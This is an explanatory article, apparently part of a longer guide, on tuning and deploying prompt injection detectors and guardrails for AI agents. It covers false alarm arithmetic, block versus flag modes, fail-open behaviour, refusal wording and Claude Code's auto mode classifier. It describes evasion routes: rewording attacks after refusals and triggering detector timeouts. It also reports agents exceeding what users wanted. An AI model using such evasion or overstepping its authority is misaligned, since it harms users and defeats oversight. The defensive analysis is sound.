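When $\pi$ is small, lowering $F$ helps far more than raising $R$, as the table shows for the same million messages.

| Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
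|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 1% | 975 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 97.5% | 0.5% | 975 | 4,995 | 16.3% |
| 97.5% | 0.1% | 975 | 999 | 49.4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |

Even perfect recall barely changes the first row. A detector that misses a fifth of the attacks but raises a tenth as many false alarms has about five times the precision.

Shire and Kim made the same calculation for detectors they had trained. At the same threshold, their DeBERTa classifier had a precision of 89.3% with nine harmless messages for every attack and 7.0% with 999. A smaller classifier's precision fell from 81.3% to 3.8%.

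### False alarms over a whole conversation

At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless messages is about 18% ($1 - 0.99^{20}$), if the errors are independent.

The errors often aren't independent, because people tend to stay on one subject and write in one style. A customer asking about a strange product note may set off the detector repeatedly, while another who asks about limescale never does. Shire and Kim found that their DeBERTa classifier gave 62.8% of their harmless test prompts about security and AI a score of 0.1 or less, and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. Few were near the threshold, so a customer whose harmless message scores that high probably can't get it through by changing a word or two. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all of a customer's messages or none, the chance of any false alarm drops to 1%, but a customer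 who is flagged has all 20 messages refused.

Liu's tests on AgentDojo, which cover 97 harmless tasks with 339 tool results (about 3.5 per task), allow a rough check. The third column below shows the share of tasks that would have had a false alarm, assuming independent errors and the average number of results for every task.

| Detector | Harmless results marked | Tasks affected if errors were independent | Tasks actually affected |
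|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |

Prompt Guard 1 marked the most results but affected the fewest tasks, which suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain tasks. Differences in task length also explain part of the gap. A team therefore can't use a detector's false positive rate alone to predict how many conversations it will interrupt, and should count them directly.

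Running several detectors similarly adds false alarms. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset paper from a prompt injection competition, tested the competition's detectors on 1,000 workplace emails from the Enron collection. A text classifier raised no false alarms, two versions of a detector called TaskTracker marked 4.0% and 5.7% of the emails, and a language model acting as judge marked 5.0%. A guardrail that acted on any alarm would stop between 5.7% and 14.7% of these emails, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlapped. According to the paper, the combined rate is too high for a deployed system without further calibration.

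### The case for blocking and the case for flagging

The main reason to block a detected injection is that text that never reaches the model can't mislead it. Blocking matters most when the damage would be hard to undo. The shop can apologise for a discount its assistant had no authority to promise, but it can't take back an email that contained another customer's address.

However, blocking stops only the attacks the detector catches. In the example, 25 attacks still reach the shop's model, and about ten messages from honest customers are blocked for every attack stopped. Shire and Kim point out that a block at the gateway is more final than a refusal by the model, because a user can sometimes rephrase or explain a request to the model, but a blocked message never reaches it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* adds that interruptions make people trust the safeguard less.

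Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let $p$ be the precision, $H$ the average harm prevented by blocking a real attack, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest message. Blocking does more good than harm if

$$pH > (1 - p)\,C$$

At a precision of 8.9%, $H$ has to be more than about ten times $C$. If the model would have resisted nine attacks in ten anyway, a successful attack has to do the shop more than about 100 times as much harm as a wrongly refused message. Attacks on an assistant that can email customer records could easily be that harmful, but attacks on one that can only chat about kettles may not be.

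With flagging, the 9,990 honest customers get their answers. The shop can also measure how a threshold works on its own traffic before using it to refuse anyone. But flagging alone doesn't stop attacks, so all 975 detected ones reach the model word for word. Contrast Security's *Block mode vs. Monitor mode*, a guide to protecting ordinary software, describes an equivalent in which the attacker's exploit succeeds but the operator knows about it.

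Flagging an injection is useful only if someone or something acts on the flag in time. Staff might cancel a refund before the bank pays it, or the application might answer the customer but disable the refund tool for the rest of the conversation. The second option goes beyond flagging, but it avoids both a refusal and the most expensive kind of damage.

Flags also don't show which attacks the detector missed. OpenRouter recommends flag mode for measuring "true-positive rates" on real traffic, a term that usually means recall, but measuring recall requires planted attacks or a review of unflagged messages. If staff review the flagged messages, the shop can calculate the detector's precision, and if they also count all the traffic, it can estimate the false positive rate.

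### Checking before, alongside or after the model call

Suppose a check takes one second and the model takes three. If the check runs first, the customer waits four seconds, but a blocked message never reaches the model. If the two run at the same time, the wait is three seconds.

Running the check in parallel with the model saves time but not money. With Cygnal, LiteLLM withholds the reply if the check finds a violation, but it doesn't cancel the model's work, so the shop still pays for the withheld reply. LiteLLM recommends parallel checks only for logging. A parallel check can't redact the text because the model already has the original.

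A parallel check can also finish too late to stop an agent's action. If the shop's agent can issue a refund within a second of starting, it may do so before the detector returns a result. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check when starting the main agent would be too expensive or risky, and running it in parallel when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

A third option is to check after the model has replied but before anyone receives the reply. Lakera's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends this for chat applications, screening the question and answer together in one request. This gives the detector more context, and an unseen reply that takes no action does little harm. The input has already reached the model's supplier by then, so some of Lakera's customers also screen inputs beforehand for sensitive data. For agents, Lakera recommends checking each step and blocking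 suspicious tool calls before they run.

Checking a reply afterwards works less well if the application displays it word by word, because the customer may have read half of it before the guardrail stops the rest. LiteLLM can delay the check until the full reply is ready, but unless the application also holds back the text, the customer will have read everything by the time the check finishes.

### When the detector fails

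A detector can time out, lose its connection or return nonsense. A guardrail that then lets the request through fails open, and one that refuses it fails closed.

By default, LiteLLM fails open when a Cygnal check fails, so the request continues and the log records that the guardrail failed to respond. A check counts as failed unless Cygnal's response reports no error and contains a score from 0 to 1. The default time limit is 30 seconds, so a customer could wait that long and still get an unscreened reply.

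OpenAI's guardrail library also continues by default when a check fails to run, and it reports that it detected nothing. OpenAI's example is an invalid model name in the configuration, so a typo could disable a check while every result looked clean. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead, which is worth doing at least during testing.

Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* advises teams to decide before an outage whether each check should fail open or closed. It recommends failing closed for safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and failing open for minor ones, such as adjusting tone. The right choice for an injection check depends on what the assistant can do. During an outage, the shop could keep answering questions about delivery times but suspend refunds and changes of address.

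Failing open also means that anyone who finds a message that reliably makes the detector time out can get past it without disguising the attack. A sudden rise in failed checks from one account therefore deserves the same attention as a series of detections.

### What a refusal tells an attacker

Vendors and public bodies give conflicting advice on what a refusal message should include. Lakera warns developers not to reveal to potential attackers that the system has detected an attack. *Best Practices When Integrating Guardrails*, from Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, recommends explaining clearly why a guardrail flagged the content, and giving warnings before blocking.

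The two are partly about different users. GovTech is concerned that too many false alarms will frustrate people and erode their trust, and Lakera also recommends helpful guidance for users who break a content or data rule by accident. But the guardrail often can't distinguish honest users from attackers, and at the shop's precision of 8.9%, most of the users it refuses are honest.

Hiding the reason for a refusal provides limited protection. An attacker can see from the refusal alone that an attempt failed, and can keep rewording it until it gets through. Kariyappa and Suh's attacks adapted to each refusal without being given a reason. But a detailed reason would speed up the search, especially if it identified the pattern or included a score.

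The shop could write a refusal that helps an honest customer without describing the detector. For example, the refusal could say that the shop couldn't process the message and offer a form for changing delivery details. With Bedrock, the developer writes one message for blocked prompts and can reuse it for blocked replies, so the message has to make sense to a customer whichever filter caused the block.

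When Lakera's detector for dangerous tool calls raises an alarm, its result can include tips for avoiding the alarm in future, such as making sure that a user message explicitly requests the action. These tips help a developer deal with a false alarm, but they would help an attacker just as much, so the application shouldn't display the whole result.

### Who reviews the alarms

In the example with a million messages, the detector raises 10,965 alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 183 hours of staff time. Most shops can't spare that, and a person who reads ten false alarms for every real one may start dismissing every alarm.

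A system can send suspicious tool results to a second, slower detector, so that a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. The first detector can be a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of the model running the agent. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied these probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Because the model computes that state anyway, a probe can check every tool result with little extra computation.

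Probes trained in the usual way raised far too many false alarms even for that role, because they had partly learned where in a conversation attacks tend to appear. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection but left the rest of the conversation unchanged, these probes still flagged a median of 80% of cases. Adding such harmless cases to the training data, along with harmless text formatted like an attack, cut this to 17% in applications the probes had trained on.

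The improved probes still marked a third of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The shop's records probably contain many of these, including notes telling the courier where to leave a parcel. A threshold that marks 1% of normal tool results would send about 10,000 of every million to the second check and catch a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, the median fell to 82%.

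In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides in two stages whether Claude Code may take an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a second stage that reasons about only the actions the first one blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

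The second stage also approved some actions that the first had rightly stopped. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after the second stage could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

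People still need to review some alarms, if only to find out what both detectors get wrong. OpenRouter lets them mark a detection as a false positive in its log, but this doesn't restore a blocked request. Reviewers also need the original text, which can contain a customer's address or card number. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content can appear as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs and suggests disabling the logs if that is a problem. Without them, the shop would have little to review, so it may prefer to keep the logs briefly and let only a few people read them.

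### Choosing an action by role and consequence

An application that handles every detection the same way ignores the text's role and what could happen next, both of which it usually knows. The shop might use the following rules.

| What the detector marks | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the seller's note | Remove the note and continue | The customer did nothing wrong, and the model can answer her without it |
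| An ambiguous user message, such as the one about earlier delivery instructions | Flag it and answer | It is probably harmless, and a later check can still stop a bad tool call |
| An obvious attempt by the customer to change the shop's rules | Block | The evidence is strong, and the customer wrote the text herself |
| A refund to a new bank account | Pause and ask for confirmation | The payment is hard to reverse, and asking takes little time |
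| An export of other customers' records | Refuse | No customer has the authority to approve it |

A developer can remove a suspected injection from a tool result or warn the model about it. In auto mode, Anthropic scans tool results and, when one looks suspicious, adds a warning to treat it with care and keep to what the user asked for. This suits programming, where a file may discuss prompt injection for good reasons and the agent can't work without the file. But a warning leaves the instruction in place, and in Kariyappa and Suh's tests, most of the attacks that still succeeded did so despite a warning. The shop should remove the seller's note, since little is lost without it.

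Anthropic also checks the agent's actions, so an injection that gets past the warning still has to produce a tool call that the classifier accepts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of such attacks run by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the safeguards, so the test provides little evidence of how much the safeguards add. They probably matter more for a model that is easier to mislead. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review.

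An application can ask a person to approve or reject a risky tool call. In OpenAI's software for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run pauses until someone decides. OpenAI's example is a tool that cancels a customer's order.

The request for confirmation should go to someone who would lose from the attack. If the seller's note has misled the agent into sending the customer's refund elsewhere, the customer has every reason to say no. If the customer is trying to get a discount through a false approval, the request should go to the shop's staff, because asking her to confirm it is useless.

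People also stop reading such questions when they get too many. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to keep confirmations rare. Outside the experiment, Anthropic's users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they look closely at some questions.

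When no one needs to decide, the application can refuse the action and let the agent continue. OpenAI's tool guardrails can reject a call with a message or stop the run. In auto mode, Claude receives a refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry. This matters in long sessions because false alarms add up. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, a session of 200 such actions has a 55% chance of at least one.

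Retries also give a misled agent more chances to do harm. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that tried three would get at least one through 43% of the time. Anthropic limits this by stopping the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and handing the decision to a person. If no person is available, it ends the session. A shop with a few simple tools could set much lower limits, since its agent has little reason to try a refused refund again.

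### Starting in flag mode

Vendors generally recommend starting with detection only. Lakera suggests first running its guardrail in Detect mode or on past conversations, then blocking only high-confidence detections, and extending enforcement as the team refines its settings. It accepts immediate enforcement for high-security applications, with some calibration afterwards. Contrast Security recommends monitoring for two to four weeks before blocking anything.

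Bedrock's settings show why a trial helps. A filter at high strength blocks text even when its confidence is low, though a developer might expect it to act only on strong evidence. AWS suggests reviewing these detections in detect mode and lowering the strength if they include text the developer doesn't want to block.

Lakera says that about 6,000 representative data points are usually enough for calibration. If 30 of 6,000 harmless messages set off the detector, the false positive rate is 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.3% to 0.7%, which is precise enough to choose a threshold. But if one message in a thousand is an attack, a sample of that size contains only about six attacks. Even if the detector caught all six, its true recall could be as low as about 61%. The shop should plant test injections during the trial, separately for user messages and tool results.

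The guardrail doesn't protect the shop while it only flags injections. The shop could start with an assistant that only answers questions, then let it issue refunds once the guardrail is blocking. The shop could also enforce the clearest rules from the first day, such as refusing to export customer records, because those rules don't depend on a threshold.

### False alarms in live use

Companies that run these systems have published few false alarm rates, and the figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's 0.4% is based on its own employees' real work and counts blocked actions rather than suspicious text. Lakera, which sells guardrails, reports a rate of less than 0.5% for customers who have calibrated them. The Enron emails that researchers tested in *LLMail-Inject* are real, but nobody wrote them to an assistant.

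Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with about 26 checked actions would have the same 10% chance of a block. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly real dangers or mostly false alarms, and only a review of the blocked actions would show which.
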